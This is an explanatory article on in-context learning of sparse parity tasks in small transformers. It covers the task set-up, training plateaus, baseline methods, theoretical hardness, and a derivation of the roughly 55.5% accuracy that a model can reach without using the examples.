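# Sparse parity tasks and the accuracy plateaus of in-context learning

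## What does it mean to learn a parity from examples in a prompt?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to answer a new question using examples in its input, without any change to its weights (its internal parameters). Large language models do this routinely. If a user types a few French words with their English translations and then another French word, the model supplies its translation. To study how this ability arises, researchers train much smaller models on artificial puzzles they fully control. In one of these, the sparse parity task, each input is a short row of +1s and −1s. Its label is the product of the numbers at a few positions, and the model has to infer those positions from labelled examples. Small models often make no visible progress on this task for most or all of training. When the label depends on two positions out of ten, their accuracy tends to stay near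 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The term in-context learning comes from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a large language model could pick up many tasks from a handful of demonstrations. Some researchers also use the term more loosely, for any improvement in a model's predictions as a text gets longer. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) treats that improvement and the learning of a task from demonstrations as related but distinct measurements. Only the narrower sense, learning a task from demonstrations, matters for parities.

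### The prompt

With a model like GPT-3 it is hard to tell whether a prompt has taught it something or has only reminded it of a task from its training text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got around this by training models from scratch, on no text at all. Their recipe starts from a function class, meaning a set of rules such as all linear functions of 20 numbers. To build one prompt, the experimenter draws a rule f from the class, draws inputs x₁ to xₙ at random, computes their labels, and writes out

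x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ₋₁, f(xₙ₋₁), xₙ.

The input-label pairs are the examples and the final xₙ is the query. The model has to output f(xₙ). The experimenter draws a new f and new inputs for the next prompt.

During training, the model predicts f(x₁) from no examples, f(x₂) from one, and so on, and training reduces the average error over all n predictions. The earliest predictions can only be guesses, so even a perfect learner has some average error. This is one reason accuracy figures in this literature usually refer to the last prediction, where the model has the most examples.

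The approach worked well for linear functions, where Garg and colleagues' trained model came close to least squares, the optimal method. They also checked that the model was not just looking up functions from its training. Answering with the best match among the roughly 32 million training functions would have left an error of around 0.2, while the model's error after 40 examples was below 0.001.

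### The rule

A sparse parity has two numbers attached to it, d and k. An input x consists of d values, v₁ to v_d, each +1 or −1. The rule has a hidden subset S, which contains k of the d positions, and the label is the product of the values at those positions:

f(x) = ∏ vᵢ over all i in S.

The label is −1 when an odd number of the k values are −1, and +1 otherwise. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) defines the same task with bits 0 and 1 and the exclusive-or operation. "Sparse" means that k is small compared with d. The function class has one rule for each subset of size k, which gives 6 rules for d = 4 and k = 2, 45 for d = 10 and k = 2, and 120 for d = 10 and k = 3. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), every prompt gets its own subset, drawn uniformly at random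 from all subsets of size k.

Suppose d = 4 and k = 2, and the hidden pair for this prompt is {2, 4}. Someone who sees only the examples starts with six candidates: {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. Each labelled input rules out every pair of positions whose entries have a product different from the label.

| Input | Label | Pairs ruled out | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, −1, −1) | −1 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} |
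| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | +1 | none | {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} |
| (−1, +1, +1, −1) | −1 | {1, 4}, {2, 3} | {1, 3}, {2, 4} |
| (+1, −1, +1, −1) | +1 | none | {1, 3}, {2, 4} |
| (+1, −1, +1, +1) | −1 | {1, 3} | {2, 4} |

Now let the query be (−1, +1, +1, +1). The pair {2, 4} gives +1, which is the right answer. After only four examples, +1 and −1 would still have been equally likely, because {1, 3} gives −1 on the same query.

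Two of the five examples gave the observer no information. The second input is all −1s, so every pair of positions multiplies to +1. The fourth could not distinguish {1, 3} from {2, 4}. Together these pairs cover all four positions, so their products are equal whenever the input has an even number of −1s. This is true of the first four inputs, and no number of further inputs like them would have broken the tie.

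Well-chosen examples are much faster. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe a "teaching sequence" of just k examples, each of which sets one relevant position to −1 and all other positions to +1. In our case, the sequence is (+1, −1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, +1, −1), both with label −1. The first identifies position 2 as part of the pair, and the second identifies position 4. Random examples are somewhat less efficient. Any wrong subset agrees with the hidden one on exactly half of all possible inputs, so a random example rules it out half the time. With ten positions there are 45 possible pairs, and the chance that at least one wrong pair survives ten random examples is below 5%. The prompts in Kim and colleagues' experiments have room for 119 examples, so the models are not held back by a lack of information.

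### The model and its training

The model in these experiments is usually a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a sequence of vectors, and in this task each input and each label has its own position in the sequence. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions. The network scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, converts the scores to proportions, and uses them to mix the earlier vectors into the current one. A small network then processes each position separately, so the labels of the examples can reach the query only through attention. Finally, the model turns the query's vector into a single number z, and the sign of z is its predicted label.

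Kim et al. and Bhattamishra et al. both score these predictions with cross-entropy loss. For a true label y of +1 or −1 and a model output z, the loss can take the form log(1 + e^(−yz)). An undecided output, z = 0, gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows roughly in proportion to the size of z for a confident wrong one. In each training step, the computer draws a fresh batch of prompts, averages the loss over them, uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each weight would lower that average, and shifts all the weights slightly that way. Because the data is fresh at every step, training loss and test loss are nearly equal, as Gopalani and Hu (2025) point out for their own experiments in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. A stalled model in such a set-up therefore does equally badly on training data and new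 cases, so memorisation does not explain the stall.

### Two kinds of learning

"Learning" now refers to two different processes, and much of the confusion about these experiments comes from conflating them. Brown and colleagues call these the outer loop and the inner loop. The outer loop is training, in which gradient steps change the weights. The inner loop takes place while the model reads one prompt, and the weights stay fixed.

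The elimination in the table above happens in the inner loop. When the next prompt arrives, the model loses what it worked out about {2, 4}, and all six pairs are possible again. The outer loop has to produce weights that carry out a procedure like this on any prompt. As Bhattamishra and colleagues put it, "each sequence is a learning problem", and the model has to acquire a learning algorithm.

Nobody tells the model which algorithm to use. It could use elimination or, more crudely, find the earlier input that most resembles the query and copy its label. This cruder method works better than one might expect, because inputs that match at the relevant positions are on average a little more alike overall. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured 81.7% accuracy for it on parities of two bits out of ten, with 139 examples to search. The algorithm the model runs on the prompt also doesn't have to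 resemble gradient descent. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a paper on compositionality in language and neural networks, makes the general point that an inner-loop algorithm may have a different learning rate or updating procedure from the outer loop that produced it. The two can therefore learn at very different speeds. Ten examples are usually enough to identify the two relevant bits, while training a model to do this may take many thousands of steps, or fail.

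"A new rule for every prompt" also needs qualifying, because small parity tasks reuse their rules. In Garg and colleagues' linear task there are infinitely many rules, and the same one practically never appears twice. With 45 pairs and the 64 prompts per step that Kim and colleagues use, each pair appears more than once per step on average, so training soon covers all of them. The model still has to work out which pair applies to each prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether in-context learning means acquiring a new task or recognising an old one. For small sparse parities, it means picking the right rule from a known list.

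Redrawing the rule matters because it prevents a model from relying on memorized answers. Kapl and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten characters. In one version of their task, each character class keeps the same label throughout training, so a model can either compare the query with the labelled images in the prompt or use a memorized label. Accuracy on a test that can only be solved by comparison rose early, then gradually declined as the models came to rely on memorized labels. In the other version, the labels change with every sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help. All the models tested on this version ended up close to 100% accuracy on the in-context task, though some got there much earlier than others. Sparse parity with a redrawn subset is like the second version, because a model cannot solve it without using the examples.

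### Fixed parity

"Sparse parity" also refers to an older and more widely studied task, in which the experimenter picks the hidden subset once and keeps it for the whole of training. The model receives one input at a time, with no examples beside it, and has to output the label. Training stores the subset in the weights. The name "fixed parity" distinguishes this task from the in-context one.

The standard treatment is *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* by Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022). They trained many kinds of network, including transformers, on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four relevant positions. Every architecture could find the hidden subset, although the transformers needed larger batches than most of the others. But a network that finds the subset this way has not learned how to infer a subset from examples. If the subset changes, the network's accuracy drops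 to exactly 50%, because two different parities agree on half of all inputs.

The names and notation papers use for sparse parity do not show which version of the task they mean. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses "(d,k)-sparse parity" for the fixed task, but its list of experiments also includes an in-context task, linear regression, that draws a new rule for each sequence. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also uses the fixed task, with three relevant bits out of 40. Readers can tell which version a paper studies by checking when the subset changes.

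Bhattamishra and colleagues' results show that this difference matters in practice. Their prompts had 140 points, with a hidden pair among ten bits. A plain feedforward network trained by gradient descent on the first 139 points of one such problem, which is fixed parity on a small dataset, reached 100% accuracy. Their transformer, which had to get the answer by reading the same number of points in its prompt, scored 53.7% after extensive tuning. Weight updates can easily extract a pair from that many examples, but success on fixed parity is weak evidence that they can also produce a model that extracts pairs from its prompt.

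### The shape of the training curve

The two tasks do have similar training curves. Loss falls a little at the very start, or not at all, and then stays almost level for a long time. This plateau, if it ends, tends to end abruptly, and accuracy then climbs to near its maximum in a small fraction of the time the plateau lasted. Garg and colleagues noticed the pattern when they trained on linear functions without starting with simpler ones. The plateau's length varied from run to run and seemed to grow with the number of dimensions; at 50 dimensions the loss barely moved in 500,000 steps. Gopalani and Hu call the pattern "abrupt learning" and find it in simple arithmetic tasks too. The timing depends partly on chance. In the synthetic experiments of *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models that differed only in their random starting weights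 learned the parts of a task in different orders and at different times.

Transformers trained on in-context sparse parity may never leave the initial loss plateau. Kim and colleagues trained transformers on parities of two bits and of three bits out of ten, each task by itself, and none left the plateau within a million steps. When they mixed in other tasks, the same kind of model went through a single plateau and then its loss dropped rapidly.

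The two tasks also plateau at different accuracies. On fixed parity, the network performs close to chance during the plateau. Barak and colleagues prove that, for one idealised architecture, the error stays at 49% or more for almost all of the time before the solution appears. On in-context parity over pairs of bits chosen from ten, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy plateaued around 55%, and they took the five points above chance as a sign that the model had learned something.

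## Why are sparse parities used to study in-context learning?

For sparse parity, a few lines of arithmetic show what accuracy a model could reach by guessing, by using a crude trick, or by learning perfectly. An accuracy of 55% is hard to interpret without these baselines, which nobody can calculate exactly for translation or sentiment classification. Bhattamishra and colleagues chose Boolean functions (rules that map bits to a yes-or-no label) partly for this reason. Learning theorists already know how many examples many classes of these functions require, so an experimenter can tell whether a model failed for lack of data.

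### Every wrong guess scores 50%

Most of the task's useful properties follow from one fact about pairs of parities. Write f_S for the parity over a subset S, and measure the correlation of two parities by the average of f_S(x)·f_T(x) over all inputs x. This average is 1 if S and T are the same subset and 0 if they differ. The proof takes two lines:

1. A position in both S and T contributes vᵢ² = 1, so f_S(x)·f_T(x) is the product of the values at positions in exactly one of the two subsets.
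2. If S and T differ, at least one such position exists. Its value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so the product averages to 0.

Mathematicians call two functions orthogonal if their correlation is zero. Two functions that only output +1 and −1 are orthogonal if they agree on exactly half of all inputs.

When T is the empty subset, its parity is always +1, so the fact implies that labels are balanced and a constant answer scores 50%. Other Boolean tasks often lack this balance. For example, a conjunction is true only when each of several chosen bits has a required value, so on uniform inputs a constant "false" can be right more than 99% of the time. Bhattamishra and colleagues had to alter the inputs for that task, and a constant answer still scored 69.9%.

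By the same fact, no proper subset T of the hidden subset S predicts the label. Someone who knows that position 2 belongs to the pair {2, 4}, but doesn't know the other position, still can't predict the label better than chance. A learner therefore cannot find the positions one at a time by checking which bits correlate with the label. Bhattamishra and colleagues included a baseline that does roughly this, weighting each position by its average product with the label. It scored 80.9% on majority functions, where the label is the more common value among the relevant bits, and 48.5% on parities of two bits out of ten.

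A wrong guess of the right size scores 50%, even if some of its positions are correct. If the answer is {2, 4}, then {2, 7} scores 50%, and so does {1, 7}, which has no correct positions. Barak and colleagues point out that a learner that only measures correlations can't tell the wrong subsets apart and has to search through them.

In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this obstacle by including the running products in each example as well as the final label. For the pair {2, 4}, these are the value at position 2, followed by the product of positions 2 and 4. The first value alone can reveal one relevant position. With three to seven relevant bits out of 15, models trained on about 122 rules exceeded 95% accuracy on rules absent from training. At seven relevant bits, there were more than 6,300 such rules. Without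 the running products, models trained with two relevant bits out of ten stayed only slightly above chance, however many rules they trained on. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because running products also give the model more labels to learn from. Abedsoltan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model choosing among d positions at each step, instead of among all subsets of size k at once.

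Their work also shows that a class whose rules can be listed is convenient, because the experimenter can choose exactly which ones to withhold. With three relevant bits out of ten, withholding every rule that contained both positions 4 and 6 did little harm, leaving accuracy on those rules at 96.2%. Withholding every rule with position 5 as the middle of its three positions reduced accuracy on the withheld rules to 45.6%.

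### The examples contain enough information

The two numbers d and k determine how many rules a learner has to choose between. Since each random example removes about half of the wrong rules, an average of 44/2ʲ wrong ones out of 45 candidates survive j examples. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Task (d, k) | Rules | Wrong rules left after 10 examples | After 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
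| (10, 2) | 45 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| (10, 3) | 120 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| (20, 3) | 1,140 | 1.1 | 0.001 |
| (15, 7) | 6,435 | 6.3 | 0.006 |

A learner that answers with any rule that fits the examples errs only when that rule is wrong, and then on half of all queries. When the parity depends on two of ten variables, its accuracy after ten random examples is therefore at least 97.8%. The best possible score is effectively 100% with the 119 examples in Kim and colleagues' prompts, and 55.5% without them.

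Five labels can form only 32 patterns, so five examples can't distinguish all 45 rules if whoever chooses the inputs doesn't know the hidden pair. The two-example teaching sequences described earlier avoid this limit because the teacher knows the pair and picks inputs to suit it.

Even when the examples contain enough information to identify the hidden subset, a learner still has to compute it. An efficient general method is Gaussian elimination, the procedure taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. The inputs and labels are written as bits 0 and 1, and each position gets an unknown that is 1 if the position belongs to the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives an equation in which the unknowns at the positions where the input has a 1 add up to the label, modulo 2. About d examples suffice, and the computation takes on the order of d³ steps, according to *Transformers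 Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024). The method works even when k is unknown.

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested some less specialised methods with 139 examples each. The table gives accuracy in percent; the last row is calculated.

| Method | (10, 2) | (20, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| Small network trained on the examples | 100.0 | 50.2 |
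| Gaussian elimination | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Nearest neighbour, the label-copying method described earlier, succeeds on the smaller task because a close example is usually available. Ten bits allow only 1,024 inputs, so among 139 random examples there is a 78% chance that at least one matches the query or differs from it at a single position. When they differ at one position, that position is irrelevant eight times out of ten, and the copied label is right. The full calculation gives an accuracy of about 79% for copying one neighbour, close to the measured 81.7%. Bhattamishra and colleagues' version can average several neighbours, which may explain the difference. Twenty bits allow over a million inputs, so the closest example usually differs from the query in four or five places, and its label is little better than a guess.

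The small network has one hidden layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues tuned its width, optimiser and learning rate. Its accuracy falls from 100% on the smaller task to 50.2% on the larger one because gradient descent fails to find the subset from 139 examples. Those examples contain enough information, since the elimination table shows that 20 nearly always settle the larger task. Bhattamishra and colleagues picked the two sizes with this contrast in mind. A model could solve the smaller task by running something like gradient descent on its prompt, but the larger task would require another kind of algorithm.

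A transformer's failure is therefore more revealing when the parity depends on only two of ten bits. A model could check all 45 candidate pairs in parallel, which takes 5,355 small products over 119 examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that transformers may be unable to carry out Gaussian elimination because they process the prompt in parallel and the procedure is sequential. That might matter for large parities, but it can't explain much for pairs. Kim and colleagues' transformers also learned the task once other tasks were mixed in, so the architecture can represent some solution. Architecture does seem to affect whether training finds one. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), transformers struggled with in-context sparse parity, while Mamba, which reads the prompt in order and compresses it as it goes, learned it.

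### Does low correlation make a class hard?

Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for a property of a function class that would predict how well transformers learn it in context. The number of functions in the class did not predict this, and neither did its VC dimension, a standard measure of how many examples are needed to learn a class in the worst case. Sparse disjunctions (an "or" over a few bits) and sparse parities have similar VC dimensions, but transformers reached 99.9% accuracy only on the disjunctions. The pairwise correlation between functions in the class was a better predictor. To estimate it, they sampled 1,000 functions from the class and 10,000 uniform inputs, averaged the correlation over pairs of functions, and took the absolute value of the average.

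| Function class | Pairwise correlation | Transformer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Sparse disjunctions | 77.1 | 99.9 |
| 3-CNF (three "or" clauses joined by "and") | 51.9 | 95.1 |
| Majority | 20.7 | 91.5 |
| Integer halfspaces | 0.1 | 86.4 |
| Parity (10, 2) | 0.08 | 53.7 |

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the middle column must be in percent, and the parity figure of 0.08 corresponds to 0.0008. The exact value depends on whether the same rule can be drawn twice. If it can, two independent draws from 45 rules coincide with probability 1/45, which would make the average correlation 0.022, or 2.2 on the table's scale. If the two rules must differ, the average is 0. The published 0.08 fits the second case and is probably sampling noise, since estimating a true value of 0 from one sample of 10,000 inputs would produce an error of about 0.07 on this scale.

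The trend down the table suggests a link between pairwise correlation and accuracy, but the last two rows show that pairwise correlation can't fully explain the differences in accuracy. An integer halfspace multiplies each bit by a small whole number, adds up the results and reports whether the total passes a threshold. Halfspaces and parities have almost the same pairwise correlation, but their accuracies differ by more than 30 points. This is likely because the formula averages positive and negative correlations before it drops the sign. Two random halfspaces over 20 bits typically have a correlation of roughly 0.1 or -0.1, and these values cancel in the average. Any two different parities have a correlation of exactly 0, so there is nothing to cancel. A measure that dropped the sign before averaging would separate the two classes.

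The top of the table also has a problem, which Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge. They computed correlations on uniform inputs but trained some classes on altered ones. Conjunctions score 95 largely because nearly all of them are false on nearly every uniform input, an imbalance the altered inputs were meant to correct.

### How hard is parity in theory?

Orthogonality also makes parities hard to learn in the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993. In this model, the learner submits a function of input and label and receives the function's average to within some tolerance τ, without ever seeing individual examples. Barak and colleagues explain that, because different parities are orthogonal, a single query can have a correlation above τ with at most about 1/τ² of them. For all the others, the reply can be the same uninformative number. A learner that makes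 T queries therefore needs T/τ² to be at least on the order of dᵏ, which is hardly better than trying every subset.

The result matters for neural networks because a training gradient is also an average over examples, known only approximately. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a variant of gradient descent on a two-layer network matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. In their analysis, the dᵏ in the bound counts queries, not examples or training steps. Each example yields a separate gradient value for every input weight of a neuron, so about dᵏ⁻¹ examples amount to dᵏ queries. With large batches, the number of training steps grows only as k log d.

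Experiments on fixed parity also show that larger subsets are harder to learn. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a small feedforward network and a GPT-style transformer both did worse as k increased when each was trained for 10,000 steps.

The bound is very weak for in-context parity with two relevant bits out of ten. With d = 10 and k = 2, dᵏ is 100, and there are only 45 subsets to try. At a tolerance of 0.1, a single query may distinguish up to 100 parities. The theory implies serious difficulty at larger sizes, such as ten relevant bits out of 100, where there are about 17 trillion subsets.

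The theorem also may not apply here. Kim and Suzuki prove a version for gradient-based training when k grows in proportion to d, and they stress that it requires the model to process each example separately. A transformer reading a prompt can use attention to compare examples directly. The bound would constrain the procedure the transformer runs on the prompt only if that procedure resembled gradient descent, and even then 139 examples exceed 100. The theorem may not apply to the transformer's own training either, because the target is one fixed mapping from prompts to answers and the hidden parity changes between prompts. The classical result is therefore a good reason to regard parity as a demanding test in general, but a poor explanation for why a transformer fails when there are 45 candidates.

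### What the task leaves out

The labels in these prompts contain no errors. Gaussian elimination breaks down with noisy labels, because one wrong equation can spoil the solution. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) notes that researchers believe large noisy parities are hard for every efficient algorithm, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this. Checking 45 candidate pairs would still be manageable even with noise. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, the true pair would match about 107 of 119 examples and a typical wrong pair about 60. But a model trained on clean labels may well have learned to discard a rule after a single mismatch, and its accuracy on clean prompts wouldn't show this.

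In parity tasks, a nearly correct rule also predicts no better than any other wrong rule. In linear regression, nearly correct weights give nearly correct predictions, and most tasks that people give to language models are probably closer to regression in this respect. But this property of parity can't be the only cause of plateaus, because Garg and colleagues also saw them with linear functions.

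Language tasks also differ from parity tasks because their inputs alone can hint at the task. A list of French words suggests translation or grammar before the reader has seen any answers, and a model trained on ordinary text has met many such lists. The inputs of a parity prompt are random bits, which carry no information about the hidden subset without their labels. This makes the experiment easier to interpret, but it also removes cues that a language model could use to recognise a task.

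## How accurate can a model be if it ignores the examples?

The query in a parity prompt contains a little information about its own label, although it contains none about which subset is hidden. Suppose again that the label depends on two positions out of four. If the query is (+1, +1, +1, +1), every pair of positions multiplies to +1, so the label must be +1 whatever the examples are. If the query is (+1, +1, −1, −1), four of the six pairs multiply to −1, so −1 is the right answer two times out of three. For (−1, +1, +1, +1), the query in the earlier worked example, three pairs multiply to +1 and three to −1, so the query gives no information about the label.

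A no-context predictor sees the query but not the examples. The highest accuracy such a predictor can reach is the task's accuracy floor. A model's accuracy is evidence that it uses the examples only if it is above this floor. The floor is 62.5% when the label is the parity of two positions out of four, and 55.5% when it is the parity of two out of ten.

### The best answer to each query

A no-context predictor amounts to a fixed list of answers, one for each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit queries. The answer to one query doesn't restrict the answer to another, so the best list gives the best answer to each query separately. That answer is the label, +1 or −1, that more of the 45 pairs give on the query. It is the more probable label because the experimenter draws the pair uniformly and independently of the query.

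*Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the plateau study described earlier, also defines the "optimal no-context function" for such tasks as a majority vote of all rules in the class. The formula returns −1 in a tie, which doesn't reduce accuracy because either answer would be right half the time.

For pairs, the vote depends only on m, the number of −1s in the query. A pair has the product −1 when it contains one −1 and one +1. There are m ways to choose the −1 and d − m ways to choose the +1, so m(d − m) of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs give −1. With d = 10 the counts are:

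| −1s in the query (m) | Queries | Pairs giving −1 | Pairs giving +1 | Best answer | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 45 | +1 | 45 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 36 | +1 | 360 |
| 2 | 45 | 16 | 29 | +1 | 1,305 |
| 3 | 120 | 21 | 24 | +1 | 2,880 |
| 4 | 210 | 24 | 21 | −1 | 5,040 |
| 5 | 252 | 25 | 20 | −1 | 6,300 |
| 6 | 210 | 24 | 21 | −1 | 5,040 |
| 7 | 120 | 21 | 24 | +1 | 2,880 |
| 8 | 45 | 16 | 29 | +1 | 1,305 |
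| 9 | 10 | 9 | 36 | +1 | 360 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 45 | +1 | 45 |

The last column is the number of queries times the number of pairs for which the best answer is right. It adds up to 25,560. There are 1,024 × 45 = 46,080 equally likely combinations of query and pair, so the floor is 25,560/46,080 = 0.5547. This agrees with the 0.55 that Kim and colleagues give as the expected accuracy of their no-context function.

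For a balanced query, the product is more likely to be −1 because the pair must consist of two different positions. In a query with five +1s and five −1s, each position has the opposite sign to five of the other nine and the same sign as four, so the product is −1 with probability 5/9. For a lopsided query, such as one with nine +1s and one −1, two positions usually match, so the product is more likely to be +1. The best answer changes from −1 to +1 when the difference between the numbers of +1s and −1s exceeds √d, which is about 3.2 for d = 10. It is therefore −1 for a six-four split and +1 for a seven-three split.

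### Why 55% is not chance

A constant answer scores 50% on this task, and answering with the product of a randomly picked pair scores only 51.1%, because the pick is right once in 45 times. The majority vote does better because its answers have a correlation of 0.109 with each of the 45 parities. This gives it an accuracy of (1 + 0.109)/2, or 55.5%, whichever pair is correct.

This predictor answers −1 on 672 of the 1,024 queries, about 66%, although only half of the labels are −1. On the 89% of queries that contain between three and seven −1s, it is right only 53% to 56% of the time. The other 11% of queries account for more than a third of its total gain over guessing.

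A model that ignores the examples is equally accurate at every position in the prompt, from the first input to the 120th. Even a perfect in-context learner can't beat 55.5% on the first input.

Some earlier work on this task didn't use this baseline. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared their transformer's 53.7% accuracy with the 50.6% of a constant answer and described the transformer as chance-level. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* reports that on the same task with uniform inputs, transformers did no better than random guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps. Both descriptions suggest that the models had learned nothing. But a model could also score in the low fifties by learning something about the query and nothing about the examples, and a constant-answer baseline can't distinguish the two cases. With 1,280 test prompts, the sampling error on an accuracy near 50%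 is about 1.4 points, so 53.7% fits the floor somewhat better than it fits guessing.

The floor also varies between tasks, so the same score can mean different things. Bhattamishra and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method scored 55.3% on parities of three bits out of 20. The floor for that task is only 50.9%, and the score is about three standard errors above it, as expected of a method that relies entirely on the examples. A transformer with the same score on parities of two bits out of ten would have given no evidence of using its examples.

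In linear regression, a no-context predictor is harder to distinguish from an untrained model. For tasks with numerical answers, the best no-context answer under squared error is the average of all the rules' answers, not the majority vote. If the weights of the linear functions are centred on zero, as in the usual version of the task, this average is zero for every query, so a model can output it without having learned anything about the query. With parities over pairs, a no-context predictor has to use the query to raise its accuracy from 50% to 55.5%.

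### A formula for other sizes

The table for ten bits is a special case of a formula that applies to any class of rules with labels +1 and −1. Let a(x) be the average label of the query x over all rules in the class. If a share q of the rules gives +1, then a(x) = 2q − 1, and the more common label is right with probability ½ + ½|a(x)|. Averaging over queries gives

floor = ½ + ½ E|a(x)|,

where E stands for the average over random queries. The absolute value is there because a lean towards −1 is as useful as a lean towards +1. Without it, the positive and negative leans of parities over pairs would cancel exactly, which is why a constant answer gains nothing.

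For pairs, a(x) has a simple form. Let s be the sum of the query's entries, which equals d − 2m. Expanding s² gives d squares, each equal to 1, plus the product of every pair counted twice. The products of all pairs therefore add up to (s² − d)/2, and dividing by the number of pairs gives

a(x) = (s² − d) / (d(d − 1)).

For three relevant bits, a subset gives −1 when it contains one or three −1s. There are m(d − m)(d − m − 1)/2 + m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 such subsets, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. The values below come from these formulas and are shown with an upper bound, which is derived after them.

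| Task | Rules | Floor (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 45 | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| (10, 3) | 120 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| (15, 2) | 105 | 53.5 | 54.9 |
| (15, 3) | 455 | 51.5 | 52.3 |
| (20, 3) | 1,140 | 50.9 | 51.5 |
| Any subset of 10 bits | 1,024 | 50.05 | 51.6 |

The last row is the task Kim and colleagues call Parity, in which the hidden subset can have any size. Its floor is close to 50% because nearly every query by itself gives no information about its label. If a query contains a −1, adding that position to a subset or removing it flips the label, so 512 of the 1,024 subsets give +1 and 512 give −1. The only exception is the query of all +1s, whose label is always +1. This raises the floor to ½ + 1/2,048, and reducing the sampling error to 1/2,048 would take about a million test prompts. Accuracy on this task is therefore not a practical way to tell whether a stalled model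 is guessing or using the query as well as possible. A few thousand prompts are enough to tell these apart when the hidden subset is a pair among ten bits.

The upper bound comes from the fact that different parities are orthogonal, which Barak and colleagues call a key fact about them. It takes three steps:

1. The average size of a quantity is never larger than the square root of its average square, so E|a(x)| is at most √E[a(x)²].
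2. Since a(x) is an average over rules, a(x)² is the average of f(x)·g(x) over all ordered choices of two rules f and g, including choices of the same rule twice. Averaged over queries, this becomes the average correlation between two independently drawn rules.
3. Different parities have a correlation of 0, so this average is simply the chance of drawing the same rule twice, which is 1/N for a class of N rules.

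The floor for sparse parity is thus at most ½ + ½·C(d, k)^(−1/2), where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The bound is exact only if every query is equally informative. But a(x) is large for a few lopsided queries and small for the rest, so the true floor is lower, by two percentage points when d = 10 and k = 2.

If the two functions are drawn independently, the quantity in the second step is the pairwise correlation that Bhattamishra and colleagues used to predict how well transformers learn a class. This correlation, P, ranges from 0 to 1. With uniform inputs, the floor of any class lies between ½ + ½P and ½ + ½√P. For their majority functions, P was 0.207, so a predictor could score somewhere between 60% and 73% without looking at any examples, while always giving the same answer scored 55.5%. A high pairwise correlation means, in part, that a model can often predict the answer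 from the query alone. Some of the link between pairwise correlation and transformer accuracy may therefore come from the accuracy models can reach without in-context learning.

For pairs there is also a good approximation to the floor itself. When d is large, s/√d behaves like a draw Z from the standard normal distribution, so E|a(x)| is close to E|Z² − 1|/(d − 1). The numerator is four times the height of the standard bell curve at 1, or about 0.968. Half of that gives

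floor ≈ ½ + 0.484/(d − 1).

For ten bits, the approximation gives 55.4%, while the exact value is 55.5%. For 15 bits, the two agree to one decimal place. At 100 bits, the approximation gives 50.5%. The gain over guessing roughly halves when the number of bits doubles, so the five-point gain that makes the ten-bit task informative would be hard to see in a much larger task.

### The floor depends on how the prompts are made

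The floor depends only on how the experimenter draws the rules and the queries, so it is the same for a transformer, a Mamba model and a lookup table of 1,024 answers. Restricting the hidden pairs is the easiest way to change it. The floors below are calculated for uniform ten-bit inputs, with every allowed pair equally likely.

| Pairs that can be hidden | Number of pairs | Floor (%) |
|---|---|---|
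| {1, 2} only | 1 | 100 |
| Any two pairs | 2 | 75 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}, {9, 10} | 5 | 68.8 |
| All pairs that include position 1 | 9 | 63.7 |
| All pairs | 45 | 55.5 |

If only one pair is possible, the task is fixed parity, and the predictor can always be right without the examples. If two pairs are possible, they give the same label on half of all queries, where the predictor is always right, and opposite labels on the other half, where it is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. As more pairs become possible, they all agree on fewer queries, and the accuracy floor falls towards 55.5%.

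The floor, which is the best accuracy a model can reach without using the examples, depends on how the pairs overlap and how often each appears, as well as on the number of pairs. Four pairs with no positions in common have a floor of 68.8%. The pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {1, 4} have a floor of only 62.5%, because any three of their products determine the fourth, which makes the products split two against two more often. If one pair appears in half of all prompts and the other 44 share the rest, a predictor that always answers with the common pair's product is right on all of that pair's prompts and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%.

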